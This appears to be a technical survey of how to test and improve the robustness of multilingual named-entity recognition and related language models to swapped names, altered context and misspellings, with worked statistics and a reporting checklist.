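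New numbers combined with an irrelevant sentence cause much larger drops, especially in some low-resource languages. In Twi, the median drop was 13.5 points for five commercial models and 12.1 for five open ones, compared with 4.7 and 4.2 in Chinese. But high-resource languages did not always lose less. English lost a median of 8.8 and 7.7 points, more than Swahili, which lost 7.5 and 7.0.

Measuring the drop in percentage points also understates the damage in languages where a model starts with a low score. GPT-4.1 kept 83% of its English score and 68% of its Twi score. Qwen 3 32B lost only 3.4 points in Twi, but that was more than half of its starting score of 5.6%.

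The new numbers may make the sums harder, so it is unclear whether they test robustness to wording. With new numbers alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 14 points in both English and Twi. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify the errors. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash made arithmetic errors on 14.8% of the changed problems, which could account for nearly all of its wrong answers. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning or set it as low as possible, so models that work through a calculation at length may make fewer such errors. Newer models tended to lose less. With new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, Gemini 3.0 Flash lost 6 points, compared with 14.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

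DeepSeek V3 shows a clearer difference between languages. When only the numbers changed, it lost 5.7 points in English and 10 in Twi. It made language comprehension errors on 1.2% of the changed English problems and 62% of the changed Twi ones, while arithmetic errors stayed at 3 to 4% in both. Many of the Twi comprehension errors probably occur on the original problems too, since the model gets more than half of those problems wrong. Classifying the errors on the original problems would show how many appear only after the numbers change.

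## What a drop in score does and does not show

A fall in F1 after new names replace familiar ones suggests that the model had memorised the old names. Manafi and Krishnaswamy conclude that NER in low-resource languages depends "to some extent on word memorization", and that section-title prediction relies on it heavily. Memorisation here means that a model labels *Tour Eiffel* as a place because it saw that name with that label in fine-tuning, not because of the name's form or the sentence around it.

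Swapping in a new name can lower a model's score even if the model memorised nothing in fine-tuning. The new name may be rarer in the encoder's pretraining text or split into more subword pieces. It may also fit the sentence badly or have a different correct label there. Each of these possible causes needs its own control.

### Rarer names and more subword pieces

A name that is missing from the fine-tuning data can still have appeared in pretraining. mBERT's pretraining data includes Breton Wikipedia, which probably mentions *Roazhon* many times and some small villages only once or twice. *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition* (2021) accounts for this by separating names the pretrained model has already memorised, such as *Florida* and *Toronto*, from those it has not, and testing each group separately. A simpler control for mBERT is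 to count how often each name occurs in the target language's Wikipedia and replace it with a name that has a similar count. These counts are only a rough guide for XLM-R, which was pretrained on web text.

The number of subword pieces in a name can affect a model's answers even when the name should be irrelevant. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) tested 686 English first names in multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which wrong answers a BERT model chose for each name. These error patterns alone were nearly always enough to distinguish one-piece names from names with several pieces, even among names of the same gender and ethnic group. The effect was weaker in two other models. Common names tend to have fewer pieces, so part of the effect may come from frequency.

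*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) matched names more closely. It paired 200 one-piece names with names of two or three pieces that were similar in frequency, length and demographic associations. It then measured how strongly words such as *excellent* and *promising* registered inside three language models when the named person applied for a fellowship. The two groups of names still differed systematically. Nayeem and Rafiei caution that they could not observe how often each name occurred in pretraining, so the pairs don't prove that tokenisation caused the difference.

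A swap that keeps the number of pieces the same for one model may change it for another. Of nearly 500,000 first names that Nayeem and Rafiei checked, 23,095 were a single piece in at least one of 12 tokenisers, but only 4,052 were a single piece in all of them. A researcher who tests mBERT and XLM-R on the same altered file can rarely match the number of pieces for both. It is easier to record the number of pieces before and after each swap, and to report the drop in score separately for swaps that left the number unchanged.

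### Names that don't fit

Swapping one familiar name for another shows how much damage comes from the swap itself. The shuffling test of Srinivasan and Vajjala comes close to this, since it adds no new names, yet it cost 7 points in Hindi and 12 in German. A full version would use four kinds of swap, with "familiar" meaning that the name occurs in the fine-tuning data:

| Swap | If only memorisation matters | If only poor fit matters |
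|---|---|---|
| Familiar name for familiar name | no change | drop |
| Familiar name for unfamiliar name | drop | drop |
| Unfamiliar name for familiar name | rise | drop |
| Unfamiliar name for unfamiliar name | no change | drop |

Each row lists the original name first. The third row is the most informative, because poor fit can't explain a rise in score. Most real results will be a mix of the two columns, and the drop from replacing one familiar name with another can then be used to estimate how much to subtract.

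A new name can also appear in the training data under a different label. *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models* (2020) found that, in English news data, such names were harder for models than names that did not occur in the training data at all. This could affect shared-entity replacement. If the program counts a name as shared only when both spelling and label match, as the published overlap figures do, then *Brest* the football club is "new" even when the French training data often mentions Brest the port. Putting it into a sentence would test whether the model can label the club correctly despite having learned a different label for the same name. Excluding any replacement that occurs in the training file under any label avoids this problem.

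Speakers still have to check whether the intended label is right in the new sentence. Even replacing a name with another of the same type can leave this unclear, as Srinivasan and Vajjala's example with Syria and Hyderabad shows.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names in unaltered text

Researchers can avoid bad swaps altogether by leaving the text alone and scoring familiar and unfamiliar names separately. This is an old practice in English. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) reports that one older tagger scored 92 on familiar names and 57 on unfamiliar ones in part of the OntoNotes corpus. *MasakhaNER* (2021) did something similar with mBERT and XLM-R after native training on hand-labelled African news. These are average F1 scores over nine languages:

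| Encoder | All entities | Entities absent from training data | Entities of four or more words |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 79.5 | 74.1 | 59.1 |
| XLM-R | 79.2 | 73.8 | 63.2 |

Based on the second column, a perturbation test that replaced every familiar entity with an ordinary unfamiliar one should lower mBERT's score by 5.4 points, from 79.5 to about 74. If shared-entity replacement on the same data lowered it by 10 points, nearly half of the drop would have to come from something other than unfamiliarity.

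Manafi and Krishnaswamy's native models lost about 10 points, but that drop is not directly comparable because WikiANN may contain a larger share of familiar names. Splitting the WikiANN test sets in the same way would settle the question and require only the existing models' predictions on the original text.

The third column shows the weakness of this method. Long names lower the score three to four times as much as unfamiliar ones, and they are less likely to have occurred in training, so length may explain part of the gap attributed to unfamiliarity. If the model gives similar answers for altered and unaltered text after matching for length, memorisation becomes a much better explanation.

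### Form as a third source of information

Besides memorising particular names and reading the context, models also recognise names by their form. A place name ending in *Street* is easy to label even if the model has never seen it. In *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020) removed this clue from an English dataset by replacing names in both the training and test data with random strings of words. In one version, the same name always became the same string, so every *Putin* became *the united*. BERT could still memorise the strings but could no longer use their form to recognise them as names.

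F1 fell from 81.8 to 62.3. Recall fell from 89 to 76 on names that occurred in training and from 79 to 47 on new names. The model had evidently recognised many of the new names by their form. A replacement name with an unusual form could therefore lower the score even if the model had not memorised any names.

The same experiment also gives some of the better evidence that models do memorise names. In another version, every mention received its own random string, so names no longer recurred between training and test. Overall F1 fell further, to 51.6, but recall on new names rose from 47 to 54. When names recur often, a model seems to memorise them and learn less about context.

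A gentler version of this experiment would work in Breton. A researcher could choose 200 names that occur in both the training and test files, remove the training sentences containing them, retrain, and measure recall on those names in the unaltered test sentences. The researcher would also train a control model with an equal number of other sentences removed. Because the test text stays the same, rarity, tokenisation, poor fit and wrong labels cannot explain a difference between the two models. This is the most direct test of memorisation, though it requires extra training runs.

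### Average sensitivity and the worst case

Manafi and Krishnaswamy call their altered test sets adversarial. In the stricter sense of the word, an attacker searches for a change that makes a particular model fail. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) treats finding the right words to replace as a search problem, for instance. A program that draws names at random never looks at the model's answers, so it measures how much a typical swap hurts. (Shared-context replacement isn't random, but it doesn't search for failures either.)

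Random changes and changes chosen by an attacker can produce very different error rates. Suppose a model mislabels 10% of possible replacements for each name, and these failures are independent. A random replacement causes an error 10% of the time, but an attacker who can try 20 replacements finds at least one error 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). A small average drop is reassuring to someone indexing Breton news, but much less so to someone running a spam filter, because spammers can keep trying.

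Attacks can also make a model look weaker than it is, since the search may find texts whose correct answer has changed. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge English reviews, some of them altered by nine attack methods. All the altered reviews had fooled a sentiment model. People's labels differed from the dataset's on 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the originals, so the attacks probably account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. For two of the attacks, people chose the dataset's label only 55% of the time, little better than guessing between positive and negative.

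*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking judges whether a change preserves the meaning. If asked only whether the original and changed sentences are similar, people may say yes because just one word differs, even if that word reverses the meaning.

### Changed predictions behind a small drop

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes CheckList, a testing method borrowed from software engineering. CheckList's invariance tests count how often a prediction changes when it should stay the same. When the researchers swapped place names in tweets to airlines, the predictions of five sentiment systems changed in 6% to 21% of cases.

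A small drop in F1 can hide many changed results because gains and losses cancel out. If swaps make a model miss 80 names it previously got right and find 60 it previously missed, recall over 1,000 names falls by only 2 points, although 140 results have changed. Reporting gains and losses separately would show whether a small drop means that few results changed or that many changes offset each other.

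Invariance tests also need no labelled data, which is an advantage in a low-resource language. A researcher could take raw Breton news, swap names that the model has labelled as places, and count how often the label changes. However, a model that labels nothing would pass. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that tests of this kind can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model is right in general.

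### Three runs, 13 pairs and 24 tests

Manafi and Krishnaswamy report 24 significance tests, 20 of which give a p-value below 0.05. If no replacement had any effect and the tests were independent, about one of the 24 would fall below 0.05 by chance. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 20 results, but it is harder to tell which ones to trust.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, 0.05/24, or about 0.0021. Eleven results survive:

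- all four for section titles
- all four for shared-entity replacement
- both for combined replacement after native training
- one for shared-context replacement, with XLM-R after native training

The effects of combined replacement under transfer (p = 0.011 for mBERT and 0.009 for XLM-R) are not significant after the stricter correction for multiple tests, and neither are any of the given-name or place-name results. Under Holm's correction, which relaxes the threshold step by step as results pass, only the native mBERT drop for place names becomes significant again.

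The Bonferroni correction is strict when tests overlap, as these do, so losing significance under it does not disprove an effect. Combined replacement under transfer lowered mBERT's score in 12 of the 13 pairs and left it unchanged in the other. The t-test gives a weaker result than this suggests because the drops vary so much, with Sicilian and Aragonese accounting for about half of the total. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the order of the drops instead of their exact sizes, gives a p-value of about 0.0005. However, choosing a test after seeing the results makes false positives more likely, so the test should be chosen beforehand.

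Both tests treat the 13 pairs as independent, but the pairs share only eight source languages, and Spanish is the source in three of them. Averaging the pairs that share a source leaves eight values, and the t-test for the same mBERT drop then gives a p-value of about 0.04. With eight values, the smallest p-value the rank test can give is about 0.008, however consistent the results are. Combined replacement probably lowers transfer scores, but the average drop of 4.4 points is a poor predictor of the change in a new language pair.

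Manafi and Krishnaswamy also treat mBERT's weaker significance levels as a sign that it is more robust. A p-value depends on both the size of a drop and how consistent it is across languages. Under shared-context replacement, native mBERT lost 7.07 points (p = 0.0105) and XLM-R lost 6.73 (p = 0.0004). mBERT's p-value is higher despite its larger drop because its losses varied more across languages, reaching nearly 30 points in Farsi. To compare two models or two kinds of training, a researcher should test the difference between their drops.

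Each score is an average of three runs, but the published results don't show how much the runs varied. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% margin of error for a mean of three is about ±2.5 points. Some of that variation cancels out of the drop in score when the same trained model labels both the original and the altered file. Three fine-tuning runs from one public encoder also don't capture variation from pretraining. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) trained five instances of BERT and found that reliance on shortcuts can arise in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and is not fixed by the architecture.

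In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) handle these problems better. They rewrote texts with a language model and tested how well 16 embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, performed on the new versions. They also used three runs, but averaged them for each dataset before applying Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, because repeated runs on the same data are not independent evidence. They collected 4,800 human ratings of the rewritten English texts.

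### When a small drop is a bad sign

A drop can be small because of unequal replacement, a low starting score, or a model that ignores words it should use. In An and Rudinger's question-answering example, changing *Adam Smith* to *Bessie Smith* in a question about a birth year should change the answer from 1723 to 1894. A model that still answered 1723 would look stable even though it was wrong.

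Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a model fickle when it changes its answer although the correct one is the same, and obstinate when it keeps its answer although the correct one has changed. Perturbation tests of the kind in the 2024 study measure only fickleness. Ribeiro and colleagues tested for both with pairs of questions that a model had to judge as duplicates or not:

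| Change | Correct result | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same new name in both questions | same answer | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| A new name in one question only | not duplicates | 35.1% | 30.1% |

Both models failed about three times as often when the new name mattered, so the first test alone would make them look much better.

Gardner and colleagues propose contrast sets, in which people who know a dataset well make small edits to its examples that usually change the correct answer. They made these sets for ten English datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. A model passes a set only if it gets every version right.

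Ignoring context would help to explain why transfer models in most of the 13 language pairs lost almost nothing when the context changed. A contrast set can detect this by pairing sentences such as "Brest won at home", where *Brest* is a team, and "Brest lies on the coast", where it is a place. A model that always labels *Brest* as a place gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs, because a pair counts only if both labels are correct. One person needs roughly a week to produce about 1,000 examples, but 100 pairs would be enough to expose a model this insensitive to context.

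For section-title prediction, a program could create the contrasts. It would keep the four titles but replace the passage with the section that one of the wrong titles belongs to, making that title the correct answer. This works in any language with a Wikipedia and needs no labels. A model that keeps its first answer is probably not using the passage much.

### Beyond Wikipedia and two older encoders

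A drop measured on Wikipedia text may be a poor guide to the drop on news or messages. *MasakhaNER* reports that XLM-R scored 88.7 on Swahili news after training on Swahili news, but only 36.9 after training on WikiANN. The small WikiANN training set, just 1,000 Swahili sentences, explains part of this 52-point gap, but the gap is far larger than the average drop from any replacement in the 2024 study. Many WikiANN items are also bare names, and some have wrong labels, so a drop on WikiANN is unlikely to be the same size on full sentences from another source.

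The link between shared names and transfer has better support outside Wikipedia. *MasakhaNER 2.0* (2022) fine-tuned a newer encoder, mDeBERTaV3, on human-labelled data in 42 languages and tested transfer between them. Entity overlap correlated with transfer F1 at 0.6, slightly higher than for mBERT and XLM-R in the 2024 study. Geographic distance also helped predict transfer, perhaps because news from neighbouring countries covers the same people and places. Entity overlap may therefore partly reflect shared news.

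Newer encoders still have trouble with unfamiliar names. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) gives these F1 scores for Bambara, a language of Mali:

| Encoder | All entities | Entities absent from training data | Entities of four or more words |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large | 79.4 | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| mDeBERTaV3 | 81.3 | 66.3 | 78.6 |
| AfroXLMR-large | 82.1 | 67.2 | 81.1 |

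AfroXLMR-large, whose pretraining focused on African languages, scores highest on unfamiliar names, but its score still drops by 14.9 points, almost the same as mDeBERTaV3's. In this single-language test, unfamiliar names lower scores more than long names do, the reverse of the nine-language averages for mBERT and XLM-R. Results from one language are not enough to show whether the models or the data caused the reversal.

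Using a larger model may not solve the problem either. Frank and Afli found that, in three recent families of embedding models, larger models scored higher on both original and rewritten English texts, but the gap between the two scores usually stayed at around 5 points. Embedding models do a different job from NER models, so this is only weak evidence about how larger models would handle names.

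Prompted large language models also need a different scoring method. *AfroBench* (2023) includes an NER prompt for a list in which each unique entity appears once. An encoder labels every occurrence, so it can label *Brest* correctly in one sentence and incorrectly in the next, but such a list cannot show that inconsistency. To compare the two kinds of model, a researcher should reduce the encoder's output to the same kind of list and try several prompts, because a change in wording could also shift the score.

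### A checklist for perturbation reports

Readers can look for the following items, and authors can include them:

1. Original and altered scores for every language and model, as well as the drop.
2. The share of names and other words that the program changed, and the share of altered sentences that speakers of the language rejected.
3. Separate results for swaps that kept the same number of words and subword pieces, with the frequency of old and new names where possible.
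4. A control that swaps familiar names for other familiar names.
5. Scores for familiar and unfamiliar names in the unaltered text.
6. A statement of whether the replacements were random or chosen because a model failed on them, and the number of predictions that changed in either direction.
7. Some edits that should change the correct answer.
8. The spread between runs, a correction for the number of tests, and an analysis that groups pairs with the same source language.
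9. The source of the text and labels, the exact models and their dates, and at least one result on text from outside Wikipedia.

Items 1, 2 and 5 are the best place to start for a small project with little time, because they need no new training and would catch many of the misreadings described here.

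## Reducing a model's sensitivity

After a test exposes a weakness, a researcher can train the model on altered sentences, change the fine-tuning method, continue pretraining, or switch to an encoder that splits words differently. The choice depends largely on whether the researcher has labels in the target language, labels only in a source language, or just raw text.

Any of these remedies may raise the score on altered text simply by making the model better in general. A simple sum shows how much of the gain is of that kind:

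gain on altered text = gain on original text + reduction in the drop

Suppose a Breton model scores 80 on the original test and 70 on the altered one, and extra training raises these scores to 86 and 78. The altered score has risen by 8 points, but the original score has also risen by 6, so the gap between them has shrunk by only 2. More training on ordinary text might have produced both changes, so the experiment also needs a control model that gets the same amount of extra training on unaltered text.

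### With target-language labels: training on altered sentences

Srinivasan and Vajjala compared two ways of using altered sentences. Retraining builds the NER model again from the original training data plus the altered sentences. Further fine-tuning takes the finished model and trains it on the altered sentences alone, so it also works for someone who has the model but not its training data. The altered sentences had both shuffled names and changed context words. The researchers trained on 60% of them, tested on the other 40%, and averaged ten runs. These are micro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

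| Language | Model | Original F1 | Altered F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | before | 91 | 82 | 9 |
| English | further fine-tuning | 90 | 87 | 3 |
| English | retraining | 90 | 87 | 3 |
| German | before | 83 | 75 | 8 |
| German | further fine-tuning | 84 | 81 | 3 |
| German | retraining | 89 | 85 | 4 |
| Hindi | before | 62 | 48 | 14 |
| Hindi | further fine-tuning | 64 | 55 | 9 |
| Hindi | retraining | 70 | 58 | 12 |

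Retraining was significantly better than further fine-tuning in German and Hindi, on both the original and the altered tests (p < 0.001). But further fine-tuning reduced the drop in score from the original to the altered Hindi test by 5 points. Retraining reduced it by only 2, because it raised the altered score by 10 points and the original score by 8.

That 8-point rise is suspiciously large. The Hindi test has 800 sentences, so retraining added only about 480 to a training set of 15,300. But the added sentences were altered copies of test sentences, with most of the wording intact and names from the same test set. The retrained model had probably trained on close copies of many sentences in the original test. (The altered scores before training also come from the whole altered set, and the later ones from the remaining 40%.)

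The same methods also changed the names and context in both the training and test parts. Shuffling moves names around the whole set, so a name in the test part can also occur in the training part. A model could learn these names and substitutions without getting better at handling new ones. A stricter experiment would train on altered sentences from the training file, then test on a different kind of change, such as inserting names that occur in neither file.

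Results for Marathi show how narrow such gains can be. Ingle and colleagues trained MahaBERT on inputs made by joining either copies of one sentence or several different sentences. On ordinary test sentences, the model without this training scored 91, and the four models with it scored 89 or 90. Training on four copies raised the score on repeated sentences from 90 to 91 but lowered the score on mixed sentences from 88 to 87. Training on four different sentences raised the mixed score to 89 but lowered the repeated score to 88. Differences this small on 500 sentences may be due to chance, and they don't suggest that the training made the model more robust in general.

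### Adding sentences with new names

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its own sentences. It suits languages with few labels, though it still needs some labelled sentences to copy. *Enhancing NER Performance in Low-Resource Pakistani Languages using Cross-Lingual Data Augmentation* reports experiments on Urdu, Shahmukhi, Sindhi and Pashto. The simplest method swaps each name for a random one of the same type. In 32 of 100 such sentences, the verb no longer agreed with the new name. The proposed alternative matches names more closely:

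1. Group the names in the training data by their word vectors. This separates men's names from women's, countries from cities, and organisations into ten groups such as news, politics and religion.
2. For each name, pick similar names from the same group, and make five new versions of the sentence.
3. Run an existing NER model on the five versions, and keep the one for which its predictions best match the labels.

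These are F1 scores for the larger XLM-R model after training on all four languages together:

| Language | No added sentences | Random names | Matched names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahmukhi | 82.5 | 86.0 | 88.1 |
| Sindhi | 86.7 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| Urdu | 96.3 | 95.3 | 96.3 |

Random names alone produced 3.5 of the 5.5 points gained in Shahmukhi. When the model was trained only on Shahmukhi data, random names raised its score from 76.9 to 82.6 and matched names raised it to 82.4, so the grammatical errors can't have done much harm. Matching helped more when labels were very scarce. With 100 Shahmukhi sentences, the model scored 53.7 without augmentation, 52.0 with random names and 59.6 with matched names.

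The paper also reports a gain for Pashto, but in nearly every multilingual experiment the Pashto score is within 0.4 points of the Sindhi score. Such close scores are odd for two languages with separate test sets, so the Pashto results need checking before anyone relies on them.

All of these scores were measured on unaltered text, so they show that the models improved but not whether they became more robust. Step 3 could even reduce robustness, because it favours sentences that an existing model already labels correctly. Running shared-entity replacement on the models trained with and without augmentation would show whether augmentation makes them more robust.

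### With source-language labels only

In cross-lingual transfer, a researcher can change how the model learns from the source-language labels. Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2022), in *SLICER*, measured the share of attention that each token in XLM-R puts on itself rather than on the tokens around it. This share rose in the upper layers after fine-tuning on English NER. The researchers suspect that the model learns to rely on features that English names share, such as capital letters, but names in a distant language may lack.

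Their remedy changes the output layer during training. XLM-R represents each token with 768 numbers, and the usual output layer combines all of them to choose a label. SLICER cuts them into slices, for example 384 slices of two numbers, and makes each slice predict the label without the others. If there are *m* slices, the loss for one token is

loss = (1/*m*) Σᵢ CE(softmax(*v*ᵢ*W*ᵢ + *b*), *y*)

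where *v*ᵢ is a slice of the token's vector, *W*ᵢ is the matching part of the output layer, *b* is a constant for each label, *y* is the correct label, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the correct label gets a high probability. At test time, the output layer uses the whole vector again. A slice of two numbers has little room for details of spelling, so training should push the encoder to draw more on the surrounding words. Attention to the token itself did fall in the upper layers.

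With English as the source language, SLICER raised average F1 from about 23 to 32 over the ten African languages of MasakhaNER, but only from 56.1 to 57.7 over 23 WikiANN languages. Most of the gain was in languages far from English, such as Yoruba (37.4 to 49.2), while German stayed level and French lost 0.8 points. SLICER may therefore do little for close pairs such as French and Occitan. The choice of source language also mattered, since ordinary fine-tuning on Russian reached 32.8 on MasakhaNER, slightly more than SLICER reached with English.

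The score on English hardly changed (83.3 to 83.1), so SLICER doesn't simply produce a better NER model. Schmidt and colleagues did not test SLICER on altered text. If it does make a model depend more on context, changing the names should lower the score less than it would without SLICER, and changing the context should lower it more.

When the source and target languages are close relatives, adding spelling errors to the source-language training data may prepare a model for the target's spelling. Blaschke, Körner and Plank (2025) tried this in *Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?*, using standard Norwegian as the source and testing mainly on Norwegian dialects. They deleted or inserted letters in 10%, 20% or 30% of the words. Intent accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points and slot F1 by at most 1.3. The best rate depended on the encoder and the task. For mDeBERTa, it was 20% for intents and 30% for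 slots.

The intent gain is small in percentage points, but it removed about a third of one encoder's errors, raising its score from 96.2% to 97.4%. The slot gains are about as large as the variation between runs. Poor labels had a much larger effect on slot scores. The Norwegian training data were machine-translated from English, and training on them gave slot scores of around 55, compared with 77 to 81 after training on the original English. Blaschke and colleagues suspect that the translation process put many slot labels on the wrong words.

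Training on a small amount of labelled dialect text helped more than training on spelling errors. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of mDeBERTa on English and another on 2,970 mostly dialectal sentences. They replaced the English model's token vectors and first two layers with those of the dialect model. The combined model scored 84.9 on Norwegian slots, compared with 77.2 for the English model and 83.2 for the dialect model. It scored 96.0 on English slots, the same as the English model, so the improvement was specific to Norwegian.

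### With raw text: robust contrastive pretraining

Cooper Stickland and colleagues made XLM-R less sensitive to misspellings before fine-tuning, using only unlabelled text. Their method, robust contrastive pretraining, continues pretraining on pairs of sentences. Most pairs are a Wikipedia sentence before and after an edit, and the rest are a language learner's sentence and a native speaker's correction. Each training step works as follows:

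1. Take a batch of pairs, each with a clean and a faulty version of a sentence.
2. Run every sentence through the encoder and average its token vectors into one vector.
3. Compute a contrastive loss, which is low when the two versions have similar vectors and unrelated sentences do not.
4. Hide 15% of the tokens in each version and compute the usual loss for recovering them.
5. Add the losses and update the encoder.

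For a clean sentence with vector *u* and its faulty version with vector *v*, the contrastive loss is

ℓ(*u*, *v*) = −ln [exp(cos(*u*, *v*)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(*u*, *w*)/τ)]

where *w* runs over every other sentence in the batch, including *v*, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near from far. (The published formula leaves τ out of the numerator, probably by mistake.) Suppose that τ is 0.1 and two unrelated sentences have similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 to the clean one. If the faulty version has a similarity of 0.6, the loss is 0.35. If training raises that to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.02. The method also computes ℓ(*v*, *u*), so the full loss is

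*L* = Σ [ℓ(*u*, *v*) + ℓ(*v*, *u*)] + *L*(hidden words, faulty text) + *L*(hidden words, clean text)

The researchers then fine-tuned on English labels and tested in several languages:

| Task | Misspelled text | Clean text | Reduction in drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NER (WikiANN) | 69.48 → 72.37 | 74.14 → 76.34 | 0.69 |
| Language inference | 74.38 → 75.06 | 76.69 → 76.75 | 0.62 |
| Intents, flight requests | 89.65 → 94.57 | 90.68 → 95.32 | 0.28 |
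| Slots, flight requests | 62.30 → 80.68 | 71.45 → 84.07 | 5.76 |

(For the flight requests, they also put artificial errors into the English training data.)

In NER, 2.2 of the 2.9 points gained on misspelled text also appeared on clean text. Even for slots, where the drop shrank most, about two-thirds of the gain also appeared on clean text. The model wrongly labelled 21 ordinary German words as slots on misspelled requests, down from 315, and 19 on clean ones, down from 208. Cooper Stickland and colleagues believe that the method mostly improves the encoder's vectors overall.

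The contrastive loss seems to add very little. Training on the same text with only the hidden-word losses gave an F1 of 72.32 on misspelled WikiANN, almost the same as the full method's. The experiment didn't include an encoder with continued pretraining on clean text alone, so we can't tell how much the faulty sentences contributed.

### Errors or just more text?

Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, included that control. They continued pretraining Llama-2-7B, an older text-generating model, on standard German, Italian and Arabic web text, either clean or with character errors. In the version with errors, half of the documents stayed clean, and the rest had one letter added, removed, replaced or swapped in a varying share of their words. The researchers then froze the model, trained a simple classifier on its vectors with standard-language labels,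 and tested it on dialects and close relatives. These are the NER results:

| Test language | No further pretraining | Clean text | Text with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicilian | 55.2 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| Neapolitan | 47.9 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| Six relatives of German (average) | 42.7 | 42.7 | 45.7 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 50.3 | 54.0 | 52.7 |
| Standard Italian | 76.2 | 76.6 | 76.7 |

Sicilian scores rose by 5.8 points, of which 2.6 came from more Italian text and 3.2 from the errors. Standard Italian barely improved, so the Sicilian gain comes mostly from better transfer. But each dialect test set has only 100 sentences, and clean text gave better results than text with errors in Neapolitan and Egyptian Arabic.

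Across all nine combinations of language and task, including intents, topics and sentiment, text with errors raised dialect scores by an average of 4.3 points. Clean text alone raised them by 2.8 points, so about two-thirds of the benefit required no errors.

Errors may help because they make the model's tokeniser split words into pieces much as dialect spelling does. It splits Italian words into 1.82 pieces on average, Italian words with errors into 1.98, and Neapolitan words into 2.14. It splits Arabic dialects almost exactly as it splits standard Arabic, which could explain why errors helped less there.

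Further pretraining can also lower scores. For Qwen2-7B, which had more multilingual pretraining, further pretraining on clean text lowered the Egyptian Arabic NER score from 66.4 to 53.6. Using text with errors left that score almost unchanged at 66.2 but lowered the score for German's relatives from 63.6 to 62.4. These results come from a single run, but they are a good reason to keep the original model in the comparison. The training needs modest computing resources, since each Llama run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

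*DialUp!* (2025) adapts models to unseen dialects without dialect data, and one of its tools imitates regular sound differences between related varieties. Srivastava and Chiang used that tool in place of random errors and got a Sicilian score of 56.2, lower than with clean text. *DialUp!* also describes a way to adapt the dialect input at test time, which would suit someone who can't retrain the model.

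### Character-level encoders and other tokenisers

A character-level encoder still needs labels for fine-tuning, in either the target or a source language. García-Pablos, Mandravickaitė and Veršinskienė (2023), in *On Checking Robustness on Named Entity Recognition with Pre-trained Transformers Models*, compared the character-level CANINE with two subword encoders, adding random capitals and typing errors to four NER datasets:

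| Dataset | CANINE | mBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 90.1 → 87.8 | 90.7 → 85.5 | 88.3 → 83.3 |
| Spanish news | 85.7 → 83.5 | 87.1 → 80.1 | 88.2 → 84.6 |
| Dutch news | 87.8 → 81.8 | 90.4 → 81.3 | 92.2 → 86.6 |
| English social media | 41.3 → 33.2 | 44.1 → 35.2 | 48.3 → 41.6 |

CANINE loses the fewest points on English and Spanish news, but mDeBERTa has the highest score on noisy text in three of the four datasets. García-Pablos and colleagues put errors into the training data as well as the test data, so the table shows how well each encoder learns from noisy text, not what happens when errors appear only at test time.

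When CANINE is trained only on English and tested on other languages, it scores very low on some sentence-level tasks too, although misspellings barely lower those scores. Its average intent accuracy on voice-assistant requests was 40.5% on clean text and 40.1% on misspelled text, less than half of XLM-R's.

Reading bytes instead of characters can also reduce sensitivity. *TokSuite* (2025) compares language models with different tokenisers and finds that the one using ByT5's byte-level tokeniser loses only 4% of its score to spelling errors in English and 6% in other languages. This tokeniser also produces the longest sequences, which makes a model slower to train and run. The model with the smallest average loss across all the multilingual changes, 17%, used a tokeniser with 32,000 entries built from English text alone, so a large multilingual vocabulary is not essential for robustness.

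*TokSuite* suggests BPE dropout as a compromise. It keeps subwords but varies how the tokeniser splits each word during training, so the model learns from several splits of the same word. Srivastava and Chiang tried it in their further pretraining, and in seven of the nine combinations the resulting model did worse on dialects than one trained on clean text with ordinary splitting. A model that used BPE dropout from the start of pretraining might benefit more.
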